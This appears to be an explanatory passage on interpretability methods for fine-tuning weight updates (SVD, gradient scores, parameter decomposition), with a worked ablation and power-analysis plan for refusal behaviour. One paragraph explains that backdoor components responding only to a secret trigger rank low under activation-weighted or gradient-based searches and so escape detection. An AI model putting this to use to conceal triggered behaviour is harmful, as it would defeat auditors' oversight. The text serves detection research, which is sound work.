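| Gradient score | A smooth measure of the behaviour and inputs that show it | Saturation, interactions and the effects of large edits |
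| Angle to a benign update | A short clean fine-tune on the same task | Harmful directions that the benign update shares |
| Trained parameter decomposition | A long training run over representative data | Behaviours that the data never evoke |

Weighting by activations can make a backdoor harder to find. If the researcher estimates the activation weighting from ordinary text, a component that responds only to a secret trigger ranks low because it has almost no average effect on the layer's output. The plain singular value has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on the trigger appearing in the text. Gradient scores have a similar problem, because the researcher can't measure how a component contributes to a behaviour without inputs that produce that behaviour. Even with suitable inputs, some gradient-based edits to LoRA adapters did no better than random ones.

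Parameter decomposition makes causal importance part of the search for components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) learns rank-1 pieces of the weight matrices and predicts which pieces matter for each input. It trains the pieces so that randomly removing or shrinking the supposedly unimportant ones leaves the model's output nearly unchanged. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. This is a stricter test because random combinations might rarely expose a harmful interaction. Unlike singular components, the pieces don't have to be perpendicular.

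These methods are harder to apply to ΔW. They learn a decomposition of a whole model's weights, so a piece may combine something from the base model with something fine-tuning added. A piece that matters only when a trigger is present would also seem unnecessary on ordinary data that lacks the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan noted in 2025 that it was still unclear whether such methods would scale.

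The blog post *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) applied singular value decomposition (SVD) and VPD to the same 13-billion-parameter model. In one layer 5 matrix, the top output direction of the weight change had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with a direction that detects an authoritative tone. The SVD analysis took 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. The VPD run needed a data-centre GPU and ended after 11,800 of 50,000 planned steps.

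bigsnarfdude concludes from the two results that fine-tuning wrote the direction into layer 5 using many components. But the reported VPD result for that layer is for a different matrix, and VPD decomposed the fine-tuned weights, not their change. The post also reports no ablation of the direction, so the cosine similarity is evidence for detection at most.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests refuses 97% of them. A researcher has decomposed one matrix's weight change and wants to know whether refusal depends on any of the ten largest components. The following plan tests this. To test whether the components induce refusal, the researcher would instead add them to the base weights.

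1. **Fix the behaviour and the counterfactual.** Choose new harmful requests and a rule for scoring refusals before running any ablation. Record the log-odds of refusal as well as the yes-or-no result. Use component removal, which asks what the model would do without that part of its fine-tuning.

2. **Match the formatting.** Give every version of the model the same chat template, system prompt and decoding settings, because a template mismatch can by itself look like an effect of fine-tuning.

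3. **Measure single removals and the full curve.** Remove each of the ten components alone, then remove the top k together for every k from 1 to 10.

4. **Add controls at k = 1, 5 and 10.** Remove the k smallest non-zero components, and separately remove five random sets of k components. Neither control matches the size of the top k, so two more are needed. One shrinks the whole update to the size it has after the top k are gone. If those components hold a share s of its squared size, the researcher multiplies ΔW by √(1 − s), which is 0.8 when s = 0.36. The other subtracts σᵢaᵢvᵢᵀ instead of σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the aᵢ are random perpendicular unit vectors. This changes the layer's output by the same length for any given input, but in different directions.

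5. **Measure general ability.** To check for general damage, test each version on harmless requests, ordinary text and an unrelated benchmark, and read a sample of replies from every condition.

6. **Try other removal orders.** Remove the ten components in five random orders. If refusals rise at some step, test the components involved separately and together on new prompts.

The number of prompts depends on the smallest effect that matters. To detect a fall in the refusal rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, each condition needs about

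n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 0.97 to 0.92 requires 7.85 × 0.1027 / 0.0025, or about 320 prompts per condition. With 100 prompts, as in Nakamura's experiment, the chance of detecting it is about one in three. Testing all ten components with a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to about 550 prompts per condition.

These figures are for independent samples of prompts in the two conditions. Running the same prompts in both conditions and comparing the results in pairs can require fewer prompts. If the ablation changes 5% of prompts from refusal to compliance and none from compliance to refusal, about 160 prompts are enough. If it changes 7% from refusal to compliance and 2% from compliance to refusal, the refusal rate still falls by 5 percentage points, but about 280 prompts are needed.

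The plan has 84 conditions. Of these, 20 cover the intact model, the single removals and the rest of the curve, 24 are controls, and 40 cover the five random orders. With 320 prompts per condition, testing one matrix requires about 27,000 short replies, plus the tests of general ability.

The researcher also needs to say how small an effect must be for a component to count as inert. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points in either direction. With 320 prompts per condition and refusal rates near 0.97, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 points on either side of the measured difference. The component would count as inert if that difference were smaller than about 2.4 points, because the whole interval would then fall within the limit.
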